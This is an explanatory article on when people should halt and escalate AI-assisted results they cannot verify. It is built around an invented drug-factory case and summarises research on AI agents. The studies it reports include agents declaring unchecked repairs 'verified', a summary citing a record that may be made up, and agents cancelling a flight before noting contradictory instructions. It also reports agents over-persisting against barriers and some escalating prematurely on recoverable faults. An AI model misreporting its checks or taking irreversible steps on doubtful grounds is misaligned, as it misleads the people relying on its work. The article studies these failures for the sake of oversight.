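# When to stop and escalate an AI-assisted result that cannot be verified

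## What it means to stop on an AI-assisted result

An AI-assisted result is any text, figure, code, classification or recommendation that an AI system produced in whole or part and that a person is about to rely on. Often the person can check it easily, by opening the cited source, running the tests or repeating the calculation. Sometimes the result cannot be checked, or cannot be checked in time. The person can then accept the risk and carry on, look for another way to check, or stop the work that depends on the result and escalate, which means passing the decision to someone with the knowledge or authority they lack.

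Stopping on an AI-assisted result means keeping that one unconfirmed result out of a decision that may be hard to undo until a named person has settled how to handle it. Stopping doesn't mean the result is wrong, and the rest of the task can continue.

### An invented case: the missing record

In an invented case, a batch of tablets has failed a test at a drug factory, and an analyst is looking for the cause. She asks a language model with access to the company's archive to summarise 40 closed deviation records. The model produces a clear, well-organised summary and proposes that the cause is a worn seal on a mixer, which an earlier record supposedly identified as the source of the same fault. She looks up that record under the number in the summary and finds nothing. Her login may not reach that part of the archive, the last software change may have given the record a new number, or the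 model may have made it up. A decision on the batch is due when her shift ends in three hours.

The US drug regulator, the FDA, defines a deviation as a "departure from an approved instruction or established standard" in its guidance on manufacturing active drug ingredients. Manufacturing rules do not always define the term. Mead writes in *Deviations Corrective Actions* that in practice it means a failure to meet a specification or follow a procedure, and that some deviations are deliberate, such as a planned departure from procedure for an emergency repair. A deviation record is the report on one such event, and the company closes the record when it has finished with it.

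The quality unit is the part of the company with authority to approve or reject the batch. The FDA describes it as independent of production, and in a small firm it may be one person. While the unit decides, the batch is on hold, which means it can't be used until someone releases it. The FDA calls this quarantine when it applies to materials, whether they are isolated physically or by any other effective means. A document can also be on hold. For example, the analyst's draft report on the cause can be on hold while she continues reading the other records.

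The analyst's difficulty began when she asked for a summary and received a diagnosis. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) argues that evidence of a system's ability to retrieve and summarise old deviations does not show that it can determine a root cause, even when the model and the records are the same. Drapeau advises drug manufacturers and supports this distinction with argument rather than an experiment.

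### What counts as verification

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's entry *verification* defines the term as confirmation, through objective evidence, that something meets specified requirements. The evidence can come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. For AI-assisted results, the definition must also require that the evidence be independent of the system that produced the result.

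The analyst therefore needs to know what would have to be true for the result to be right, and where she could check it without the model. The citation is correct only if a record with that number exists, concerns this mixer and names the seal as the cause, which she can confirm only in the archive. She can investigate the cause itself in other ways, such as by reading the mixer's maintenance log or asking a mechanic to inspect the seal. These checks could show that the seal is worn even if the record is never found, but not that it spoiled this batch.

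Asking the same model again is the easiest of several activities that feel like verification but supply no such evidence. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models judged 71.0% of the wrong answers correct. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than errors from the other models. Hiding the original answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much either, because in 79.0% of the known-wrong cases the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it.

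Medical images are a hard case, and Jin and colleagues measured lower rates of false acceptance on general images. But larger models also repeat their errors, so two runs can agree on a wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4, Kimi K3 and four other models on a task that required following paths through a picture and listing eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model, even though the number of possible sequences is very large.

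Disagreement between runs is more useful. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model that Apple ships on its devices. They drew several answers to each question and withheld the answer when these conflicted. Confident answers to questions with a false premise fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions that still received an answer rose from 43% to 83%. The method required extra computation and left more questions unanswered. If the analyst reruns her summary and gets a different cause, she knows that something is wrong, but getting the same cause again is weak evidence that the summary is right.

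Reading for plausibility is weaker still. Pandey and colleagues collected 3,019 short answers that the Apple model had given with high stated confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For three comparable models the score was between 0.54 and 0.64. The test left out meaning, and a reader who knows the subject may well notice that a claim is wrong. She is then checking it against her own knowledge, which is independent of the model, rather than judging it by fluency and tone.

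Drapeau objects that asking a model to explain its answer yields more output from the same model, with no guarantee that it describes how the model reached the answer. Experiments support this objection for some models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing single steps from the stated reasoning of most general-purpose models hardly ever changed the answer, so the answer didn't depend on those steps. Answers from models specially trained in reasoning depended more on the stated steps. For OpenAI's o4-mini, between 74% and 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks.

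It is less clear than one might expect that explanations mislead their readers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight hard exam problems, each with an AI answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and the participants had no practical way to check them. Those who saw only the answers accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones, compared with 58.0% for those who also saw an argument for each answer. With 25 people in each group judging four wrong answers each, that gap is about four judgments out of 100. The arguments raised acceptance of right answers by more, from 60.4% to 74.0%. Showing arguments for and against each answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 46.9%.

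Other experiments found more benefit from explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants answering law-school admission questions recovered from 27.5% of the AI's errors when they saw only its prediction and from 47.5% when they also saw its explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. An explanation can thus help a reader who has something to check it against. But even the best result in the admission test left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. It is sensible to use an explanation as a list of things to look up, which is how the analyst came to search for the record.

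### Why a check may be out of reach

A result can resist verification for quite different reasons, and the reason largely decides whether waiting will help.

| What blocks the check | In the batch case | Is it temporary? |
|---|---|---|
| The source is missing or out of reach | The record number leads nowhere | Yes, if an archivist can retrieve the record; no, if it never existed |
| The checker lacks the competence | She cannot judge whether a worn seal could cause this fault | Yes, once an engineer is available |
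| The check costs more than the time available | Reading all 40 records would take two days | Yes, if the deadline can move or colleagues can help |
| The check itself is broken | The archive's search function is down | Usually; it may clear on a second try or need a repair |
| No independent answer exists yet | Nobody has inspected the seal | Yes, if someone can still inspect it; no, if the mixer has gone for scrap |

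Some temporary obstacles clear on a retry. Others last until another person acts, and waiting alone does nothing to remove those. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built on this difference for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. The researchers took software repairs that an agent could complete and added obstacles. One was a command that failed once and worked on the next try, and another was a folder that only an administrator could unlock. A third kind blocked the tests but not the repair, so the agent could finish its work but not confirm it.

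Chen and colleagues treat an error as grounds for stopping only after the agent has diagnosed the obstacle and made a reasonable attempt to get round it. If a software package is missing, for example, the agent has to try to install it and fail. Escalating before that point is a premature stop, while carrying on after the evidence shows that only outside help can settle the matter is over-persistence. The analyst would stop prematurely if she telephoned the quality unit after one failed search, and would over-persist if she ran a tenth search under the same number.

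### What sets off a stop

Three kinds of event raise the question of whether to stop. One is an unresolved limitation, which is a known gap in the result or the tool that the available checks cannot close. The missing record is an example, provided she has tried the other likely numbers and asked for access.

A near miss is an error that caused no harm, either because someone caught it in time or by luck. If the summary gives the wrong batch number for one of the 40 deviations and the analyst corrects it before it enters her report, that is a near miss. The correction fixes that entry, but the other 39 entries and the tool may also be unreliable, and that concern needs separate handling. The missing record could also become a near miss if the archive confirms that it never existed, because the analyst would have caught an invented source before anyone acted on it.

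A context question depends on facts, preferences or rules that the AI system was not given. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted 1,131 such gaps in programming and database tasks. In 42% of them, information was missing, as when a task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without setting a time limit for "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous, such as a reference to "the Middle East", which can cover different countries depending on who is asking. The remaining 22% were contradictory, such as a request about schools in northern California that named schools in the south. In the batch case, the question might be whether a "related" deviation means one on the same product or one on the same machine. Searching cannot settle this, but whoever ordered the investigation can answer it in a sentence.

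Many questions about context arise only once work is under way. When Trinh and colleagues had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ask its questions from the task description without looking at the database, the share of gaps it uncovered fell from 61% to 11%. Even a careful briefing at the start will therefore not remove the need for stop points later.

A context question also tends not to require stopping the task entirely. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for workspaces that people and AI agents share, has separate mechanisms for abstaining and for asking a question. An agent that has too little evidence, lacks authority or faces conflicting policies declares that it abstains, and the matter goes to a person or group. An agent that only needs to know which of a customer's two orders to cancel sends a short question with fixed options, and finishes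 the task when the answer arrives or a default applies.

### Stop points and their neighbours

A stop point is a condition, written down in advance, at which work that depends on a result halts until a named person decides whether it can restart. One for the factory could read, "If the proposed cause rests on a record that the investigator has not opened, the batch stays on hold until the quality unit's duty manager decides."

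Routine review differs from a stop point because it covers every result, and other work often continues meanwhile. A reviewer who reads each investigation report on Fridays might catch the missing record, but only days after the batch decision. A planned inspection point comes at a fixed place in the process whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a stop point applies only when its condition occurs. One example of a planned inspection point is the in-process control in drug manufacturing, which the FDA defines as a check during production to monitor the process and, if necessary, adjust it. An emergency shutdown halts everything at once, without waiting for a diagnosis, because harm is under way or close. If the tablets had already reached patients, the analyst would be dealing with an emergency instead of a stop point.

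The everyday advice to decide in advance when to stop prompting concerns a different kind of stopping. The University of Iowa (2026) suggests limits such as making a choice after two drafts, and warns that these do not guarantee a correct result. Such a limit saves time, but it adds no new evidence and does not pass the decision to a second person.

A note in the margin is not an escalation either. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how AI agents cope as difficulties accumulate, lists what a handover of responsibility requires: a specific recipient, a request, evidence, clarity about what the sender must still do, and an acknowledgement of the transfer. The analyst remains responsible for the missing record until the duty manager has answered.

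### The order of decisions

With three hours left, the analyst has several decisions to make, some of which depend on others. Before she can weigh a delay, she needs to know whether the record can be retrieved in a few minutes or is permanently lost. She also needs to know how serious a mistake would be before she can decide how senior the recipient must be and how quickly they must respond.

1. Sort the problem. She establishes which trigger she faces, what blocks the check, and whether another attempt, a different check or only another person could remove the obstacle.
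2. Compare the costs. On one side is the expected loss if the wrong cause goes into the batch decision, on the other the staff time and delay that one escalation causes.
3. Choose the channel, which means the recipient, the way to reach them and the time they have to answer. Here the end of the shift sets the limit.
4. Report. The recipient needs to learn what is unconfirmed, what she has tried and which decision she is asking for.
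5. Restart. Work resumes when an observable fact is true, for instance when the record is open on her screen or the mechanic has inspected the seal.
6. Learn. Once the batch decision is made, someone finds out why the summary cited a record that nobody could open, and whether the stop came at the right moment.

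## Choosing between retrying, checking further, passing on as unverified, and stopping

The analyst sorts the problem first because this determines how much of the work has to wait. She needs to know whether the fault is temporary, whether an independent check is practical, whether useful work can continue while the point is unresolved, and whether anything irreversible depends on the result. Her answers determine whether she retries, checks further, passes the work on with a statement of what is unverified, or stops and escalates.

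| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the fault clear without anyone else's help? | Retry, up to a limit set beforehand | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Is there an independent check that fits the time and budget? | Check further, then use, correct or discard the result | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Can useful work go on without the open point? | Do that work, then go to question 4 | Stop and escalate |
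| 4. Does anything irreversible depend on the open point? | Stop the step that depends on it and escalate | Pass the work on with a statement of what is unverified |

When she reaches the retry limit or a check is inconclusive, she moves to the next question. The options that take the least time come first. A retry takes seconds, a check takes minutes or hours, and an escalation also takes someone else's time. How much time is worth spending depends on how serious an error would be, and the next section gives a formula for this.

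Before starting on the four questions, she pauses any irreversible step that relies on the result until she has finished sorting. Otherwise she may not find out that the record doesn't exist until after the batch has left the building.

### Retrying

A retry makes sense when the same action could succeed a moment later, as with a search that timed out or a connection that dropped. The number of retries needs a limit, and the action must be harmless to repeat. Someone who resubmits an order because no confirmation appeared may end up with two orders.

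Chen and colleagues built both conditions into the software around a coding agent. The software retried a command only if the error looked temporary and the command was on a short list of commands that look something up. It retried up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. After a failed edit, it only checked whether the system was responding and left the agent to decide whether to edit again.

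These automatic retries did not significantly increase completed repairs. When the working environment refused two calls and then recovered, the agent coped without help in all 102 runs. When the environment was permanently unavailable, the software used up both extra attempts in all 101 runs where it stepped in. After two failed retries, it's time to look for another way to check, even though the fault may still be temporary, such as a server that is down for an hour.

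Prompting an AI system again is rarely an effective retry. According to the University of Iowa, new drafts stop helping when the remaining work concerns judgment or local context, when the user is checking accuracy instead of structure, or when the user no longer knows what to improve. It suggests that users pause before the next prompt to name what they are stuck on and consider whether they have to decide or verify it themselves. If they do, another prompt only delays that decision or check.

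### Checking further

An independent check helps only if it addresses the question that is still unresolved. *The tests passed the patch still guessed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a set of programming tasks that isolate this problem. The program handles two queues, one for returns and one for a warehouse, and the request concerns a priority called "expedite". In one version of the task, the written policy limits the priority to returns, and in another, the policy applies it to the whole platform. In the last version, both changes are plausible, and neither the request nor the files settle which is right. Passing tests show that the code runs, but not which queue the company wanted to speed up. The benchmark's rule for that version is to ask one clarifying question and stop before changing the production code.

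For a context question like this one, the easiest independent check is usually to ask whoever set the task. AI agents are poor at recognising when to ask. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, which allowed three attempts at each task, models completed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide when to ask for it, even though they had a tool for asking. Because no agent could pass without resolving every gap in the information, the difference mainly reflects missed questions rather than a lack of programming skill.

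A further check may also show that there is nothing to do. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* describes 200 programming tasks in which someone had already fixed the reported bug. Five recent models still proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug before changing any code reduced the problem, but it also led them to leave partly fixed bugs unfinished.

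ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, whose researchers ran the study, advises anyone deploying agents to define "an explicit success path for unexpected circumstances", meaning that an agent should be able to complete its task by reporting that no change is needed. Investigation forms at a factory could similarly accept "cause not established" as a valid entry. If the form requires a cause, an analyst with one unconfirmed candidate has a strong reason to record it as the cause.

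### Passing work on as unverified

Passing on unverified work is reasonable when the recipient can still correct it easily. The sender should state which part is unverified, why nobody has checked it, and what would confirm or refute it. A general warning that AI helped write the document doesn't tell the reader which parts need checking.

Coding agents often fail to say when a result is unverified. When Chen and colleagues made the test files unreadable, the right response was to save the repair and declare it unverified. Agents without a special tool for escalation did this in only 12.1% of runs.

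Agents may have properly verified some of the other repairs by testing them in a different way, but it is hard to know how many. In the runs without temporary faults, agents declared 5,674 results verified. Chen and colleagues' audit supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left the other 5,620 unresolved. Anyone who receives a document marked "verified" will also find it hard to judge that claim unless the label names the check, for example "opened the record and confirmed the mixer number".

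Work can also continue on a provisional answer. For example, the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* applies a default when nobody replies to an agent's question in time. The default should be the option that is easiest to undo. For the customer with two orders, leaving both in place for an hour is safer than guessing which one to cancel.

### Irreversible steps

Agents often see evidence against an action and take it anyway. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed by a single change, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent earned credit only for getting both right, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs.

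In one task, the agent had to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, which would have left a real traveller with no seat. They could have avoided this by reading the whole request and looking for a replacement first. The same order works for people, who can do everything that can be undone and check the results before they delete, send, pay or release anything.

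The agents were no more careful when their actions could do damage. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures occurred after it had appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools.

Some obstacles were much easier to recognise than others. On average, models handled 67% of the pairs in which a necessary tool was missing, but only 28% of those in which two pieces of evidence conflicted. A missing tool stops the work, whereas a conflict goes unnoticed unless someone compares the sources. For the same reason, the analyst's missing record is easier to notice than a record that opened normally but described another mixer would have been.

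Liu and colleagues also found that in 17.8% of runs where an agent should have abstained, it withheld the action without clearly refusing or asking for clarification. This does no immediate harm, but the person waiting for the result doesn't learn that there is a problem, so stopping should include telling someone.

### How much evidence is enough to stop

A fixed limit such as 20 minutes or ten attempts is easy to follow, but it doesn't depend on what the attempts have shown. Ten attempts are too many on a folder that only an administrator can unlock. Even one retry may be too many if the first error message identifies the cause. Chen and colleagues built their test, ImpasseBench, around the point when there is enough evidence to tell what kind of obstacle the agent faces.

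The researchers selected 102 solvable software repairs from ten Python projects, with equal numbers of small, medium and large ones. They then added twelve obstacles, one at a time, wherever they applied. Eight models attempted every combination twice, once with ordinary tools and once with an added tool for handing the task to a human. The models also attempted the tasks without obstacles. Each run could last up to 80 steps, and the experiment produced 19,371 valid runs.

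The obstacles fall into four groups. The second-to-last column gives the share of runs that ended correctly with ordinary tools, and the last column gives the share with the escalation tool.

| Group | Example | Right response | Ordinary tools | With escalation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers (six) | The agent may not change the program's files | Try the permitted ways round, then ask for help | 51.1% | 86.5% |
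| Verification limits (three) | The agent cannot read the tests | Save the repair and say what is unverified | 43.7% | 52.2% |
| Temporary faults (two) | A command fails once | Try again and carry on | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Task mismatch (one) | The reported bug is already absent | Check, then report the mismatch | 10.7% | 11.5% |

For each obstacle, the researchers wrote a card listing the observations that together establish the cause. The agent never saw the card. A program compared it with the agent's commands and their output, and marked the first step at which the agent had seen enough to establish the cause. For locked source files, the agent had to see an edit refused and either learn who owned the files or see an attempt to change their permissions refused. For a lost connection to the working environment, it had to see three failures in a row.

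The lost connection shows why one error isn't enough reason to stop. The temporary version of the fault produced the same message twice and then cleared, so after one or two failures the agent couldn't tell from the output which version it faced. Stopping at that point is premature because the task may still recover. After the third failure, the agent can tell that the connection is dead, and further calls are over-persistence.

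Two agents can fail the same repair for opposite reasons, one because it gives up at the first error and the other because it runs through all 80 steps. A score for the final result doesn't distinguish between them. Comparing each agent's stopping point with the marked step does, and the comparison is fair even if one agent meets the obstacle at step 3 and another at step 30. When only the tests are blocked, however, an agent with sufficient evidence should still finish the repair.

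Agents failed most clearly on the six barriers that required outside help. With ordinary tools, they collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 calls on average, and 34.0% continued until they reached the step limit. Only 20.3% ended within ten steps of having enough evidence. The limit was generous, since 98.5% of runs with no obstacle or only a temporary one finished within it. Agents could also have stopped sooner, because the ordinary tools let them finish at any time and declare the work unverified.

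Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in 90.4% of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87.1%. The two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached it, although they made about 11 calls after the evidence was sufficient. A model's skill at repairing software was a poor predictor of whether it would stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 67.6% of the programs when it wasn't blocked, but ran to the limit in 40.5% of the blocked tasks. Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired only 43.1% but almost always stopped on its own.

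Over-persistence also took different forms. After the connection was lost early in a task, 79.3% of Kimi's later calls exactly repeated one it had already made since the evidence became sufficient. The figure for Haiku was 5.9%, though it also made dozens of further calls. Counting repeated attempts would therefore catch only some cases, because the analyst could run a different search each time for a record she can't reach.

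### What the escalation tool and the monitor changed

Adding the escalation tool and an instruction on when to use it cut the share of runs that reached the step limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. Calls after sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with undesired workarounds after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, though part of this drop may reflect shorter runs. The agents still took about 7.5 steps to diagnose the obstacle, but they acted differently afterwards. Stopping on time did not guarantee a useful handover, since about a quarter of the tickets lacked information that the recipient needed.

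The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. In ten of 816 runs with the temporary connection fault, the agent escalated even though the connection would have recovered after the second failed call. In all ten, the agent handed over no repair. Nine were runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, whose repair rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

That fall was 13 repairs out of 204, which did not meet Chen and colleagues' strict threshold for statistical significance. Premature escalation can't explain all of it, because five of the lost repairs were on the other temporary fault, a failed command, where none of the ten escalations occurred. Across all eight models, repair rates on temporary faults changed by about one percentage point or less. In this test, the benefit on lasting barriers was far larger than the harm on temporary ones, but the balance could differ in a workplace where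 most faults clear by themselves.

All ten escalations began when the file-editing tool failed, and the agents overlooked ways to work around the failure. In 14 other runs by the same two models, the agent met the same failure and carried on. All 14 runs produced a repair, and eight of those repairs passed the tests. In four of these runs the agent tried the editing tool again, and in the other ten it used the command line from then on. An agent can therefore try to get round an obstacle either by repeating the step that failed or by switching to another method.

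Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, so the researchers added a monitor to detect telling combinations of failures. If an agent had an edit refused, saw that an administrator owned the file and then failed to change the permissions, the monitor inserted a reminder to consider what work was still possible, along with a partly completed request for help. The agent could ignore both. Whenever it escalated, a script removed the obstacle and the agent resumed with its remaining steps.

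On 102 new tasks, each tested with five barriers in turn, the monitor raised the escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. The share of tasks the agent eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Most of the gain came when the agent could not change a file, where successes rose from 2 to 43, or could not read one, where they rose from 4 to 26. When the connection was lost, the monitor gave no reminder and successes fell from 32 to 26.

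On tasks without obstacles, the success rate was 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. This result did not meet the criterion set in advance for ruling out a loss on such tasks. The experiment also covered only one model. It tested the reminder and the prepared request together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### What carries over to people

A team that often meets the same obstacle can write a similar card in advance, listing which observations are enough to stop. Unlike the agents in the test, the team's members can read the card. This is more useful than a general instruction to use judgment, because someone who has spent an hour on a problem doesn't have to decide whether that was long enough. The card also protects against stopping too soon, since it lists what to try before asking for help.

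A visible way to hand work over, such as a named contact and a short form, may also help staff escalate. The agents in ImpasseBench could always declare their work unverified, but many rarely did, and they escalated readily once they had a tool and an instruction for it. ImpasseBench had no human participants, so it can't confirm a similar effect on staff.

The agents' percentages do not apply to people. An agent can make another call with almost no effort, whereas a person gets tired, has other work and may worry about looking incompetent. These pressures could make people stop earlier or later than the agents did. The threshold of three failures is not a rule for office work either. Chen and colleagues chose it because their temporary fault cleared after two, and they describe such thresholds as experimental rules rather than universal limits.

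More importantly, the researchers created the faults and knew which ones would clear. The analyst doesn't know whether a fault will clear, and an archive closed for maintenance can look just like one that has lost a record. Her evidence can justify stopping and still point to the wrong cause. Help in the monitor experiment was also immediate and always worked, while a real archivist may be away until Monday.

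Finally, most of the obstacles in ImpasseBench produced an error message, but an AI-assisted result can be wrong without producing one. A card with instructions for a failed search won't help the analyst if she never searches.

### The "stop when unsure" rule

Workers in hazardous industries learn the rule "stop when unsure". The rule is part of human performance improvement, a field that studies how people make errors at work and how organisations can reduce them. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook, Volume 1* (2009), which the department still lists as current, is a reference on the subject for people who work in and around the department. It covers the roles of individuals, leaders and the organisation as a whole.

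The rule is easier to remember than a table of questions, and it works when there is no time for diagnosis. It also doesn't require a worker to prove that something is wrong. If the next step is irreversible and the worker can't say what confirms the result, it is right to stop immediately and work through the questions afterward.

Taken literally, though, it would stop too much work. An agent in ImpasseBench that escalated at its first doubt would fail every task that involves a temporary fault, and would abandon repairs it could have finished and marked as unverified. The analyst has many small doubts each day, and most disappear when she opens the right document.

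People following the rule can also fail to stop when they should, because it depends on someone feeling unsure. A fluent summary with a precise record number may not raise any doubt. As the experiment on Apple's model showed, length, hedging and stated confidence barely distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A stop point based on an observable fact, such as "nobody has opened the cited record", applies even when the reader feels confident.

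There is little direct evidence for the rule. *Human performance tools*, a blog post from TapRooT, which sells methods for investigating accidents, lists "Time Out (Stop When Unsure)" among 17 techniques for preventing errors. The post notes that companies have promoted some of these for almost 20 years, but that its author had "never seen any comprehensive research" showing that they work. A later literature review found supporting research for some of the techniques. It makes sense to keep the rule for irreversible steps, where an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a mistake, and to use the four questions for everything else.

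### Sorting the missing record

The batch in the invented case is already on hold, so the analyst can use her three hours to sort the problem without risking an early release.

She first checks for a temporary fault by searching for the record again and then looking up another record she knows exists. The other record opens at once, so the archive's search function is working. She tries the number in the format the company used before its last software change and finds nothing. She then requests access to the restricted part of the archive and gets an automatic reply that the archivist will be back at eight the next morning. This has taken her 25 minutes.

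Her department's card for a missing record might list these observations: two failed searches, a successful search for a known record, a failed search under the old number, and no prospect of access before the deadline. She now has all of them, so searching for another hour would be over-persistence, even if the record exists.

Next she looks for an independent check of the cause. She spends ten minutes reading the maintenance log and finds that the seal passed an inspection four months ago, which doesn't settle whether it has worn since. A mechanic could inspect the seal directly, but the mixer is in use until after her shift.

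She can do some of the work without knowing whether the seal caused the failure. She can describe the failed test, set out the batch's history and open the other records presented as most relevant in the summary. She sends this part to a colleague with a note: "The AI summary proposes a worn seal as the cause. I could not find the record it cites, and nobody has inspected the seal since the batch failed." The colleague can comment on the draft and knows not to repeat the claim about the seal.

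The batch decision depends on the cause. If the quality unit releases the batch, the tablets may reach patients before anyone discovers a mistake. If it rejects the batch and the factory destroys it, that can't be undone either. The analyst therefore stops this one step and contacts the duty manager with more than two hours left.

If the facts were slightly different, she would respond to the missing record differently. If the archivist were at his desk, she would ask him to look for it and would wait ten minutes. If the mixer were idle, she would send for the mechanic before calling the manager. And if the summary were meant for an internal discussion of recurring faults, with no batch waiting, she could circulate it with her note attached and look for the record in the morning.

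## Setting the threshold from the cost of an error and the cost of a stop

The analyst could decide to stop without estimating the risks numerically, because a batch of medicine depended on the missing record. Many cases are less clear, such as when an AI-assisted result is probably right and confirming it may take half of a colleague's morning. Whether to ask then depends on how likely the result is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how disruptive the interruption would be.

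DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, combine these quantities in a formula for AI agents that must either act on a prediction or hand the decision to a person. It works equally well for a person holding an AI-assisted result. Let p be the probability that the result is right. If work continues, a right result costs nothing and a wrong one costs the full error cost, so the average cost over many similar cases is (1 − p) × error cost. If work stops, the stopping cost is the same whether the result was right or wrong. Stopping is therefore cheaper when the stopping cost is less than (1 − p) × error cost, which rearranges to:

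**Stop when p is below 1 − (stopping cost ÷ error cost).**

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so any unit will do as long as both costs use it.

| An error costs | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much as a stop | 50% |
| 4 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 25 times | 96% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

If a stop costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and stopping never pays.

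The formula comes from pattern recognition, where engineers had to decide when a machine reading printed characters should reject one instead of guessing. The usual reference is C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), although Chow (1957) had already assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule as rejecting an observation whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, and add that the relative costs of error and rejection determine the best threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of an error to 1 and writes the threshold as 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection. This is the same formula with both costs divided by the error cost.

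### An example in staff-hours

Suppose a stop takes four hours of staff time. The analyst spends one writing up the question, the reviewer spends one looking into it, and colleagues lose two while they wait. Suppose also that a wrong result takes 100 hours to find and repair. The threshold is 1 − 4/100, or 0.96. If a result is 95% likely to be right, continuing loses 0.05 × 100 = 5 hours on average and stopping loses 4, so the work should stop. At 97%, continuing loses 3 hours on average, so the work should go on.

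Stopping can save time even when a result is right 19 times out of 20. If the analyst carries on with 100 such results, about five will be wrong and the repairs will take 500 hours. Stopping on all 100 takes 400 hours. About 95 of those stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, but she can't know in advance which ones.

The formula should include only costs that depend on whether the analyst escalates. That excludes the 35 minutes already spent searching and reading but includes the wait for a reviewer, which grows when several questions reach the same reviewer at once.

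How bad an error is can also depend on what the result recommends. Suppose wrongly releasing a batch is as bad as losing 1,000 hours, and wrongly rejecting one is as bad as losing 100. If stopping takes four hours, a recommendation to release must be 99.6% likely to be right, while a recommendation to reject needs only 96%.

The same arithmetic gives the longest time worth spending on a further check. At 95%, a check that would catch 70% of errors avoids 3.5 hours of expected loss, so it should take no longer than that. If a four-hour stop would catch every error, the limit is lower. The check leaves 1.5 hours of expected loss, so it is better than stopping only if it takes less than 2.5 hours.

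### When the reviewer misses errors

The example assumes that whoever receives the question always answers correctly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju make this assumption in their model by treating the human's preference as the correct answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the formula can account for them with a little more arithmetic.

Suppose the reviewer misses 30% of errors. If a result is 95% likely to be right, the expected cost of stopping is now 4 hours for the stop plus 0.05 × 0.30 × 100 = 1.5 hours for missed errors. The total of 5.5 hours exceeds the expected 5 hours for continuing, so continuing is now better. In general, the threshold becomes 1 − cost of a stop ÷ (share of errors caught × cost of an error), which here is 1 − 4/70, or about 0.943.

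A manager might conclude that staff should stop less often. The totals for 100 results at 95% suggest a different remedy.

| Policy | Wrong results used | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Continue every time | 5 | 500 |
| Stop every time; reviewer misses 30% | 1.5 | 550 |
| Stop every time; reviewer misses 10% | 0.5 | 450 |
| Stop every time; reviewer misses nothing | 0 | 400 |

Dropping the stops saves 50 hours but lets 3.5 more errors through. Improving the reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 90% saves 100 hours and lets fewer errors through. At this level of confidence, stopping saves time if the reviewer catches more than 80% of errors. The case for dropping stops is also fragile, because stopping saves time even with the weaker reviewer if an error wastes 115 hours instead of 100. For less certain results, the weaker reviewer is clearly worth consulting. At 80% confidence, continuing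 loses an average of 20 hours per result and stopping loses 10.

To use the extended formula, a company has to know how many errors its reviewers miss, which it can learn only by testing the reviewers. Reviewers may also overturn correct results, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Where AI models put the threshold

When an AI agent decides for itself whether to involve a person, it applies a threshold even if nobody has set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this implicit threshold in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. They used four main datasets of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. For these measurements,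 the researchers didn't tell the models the cost of an error or an escalation.

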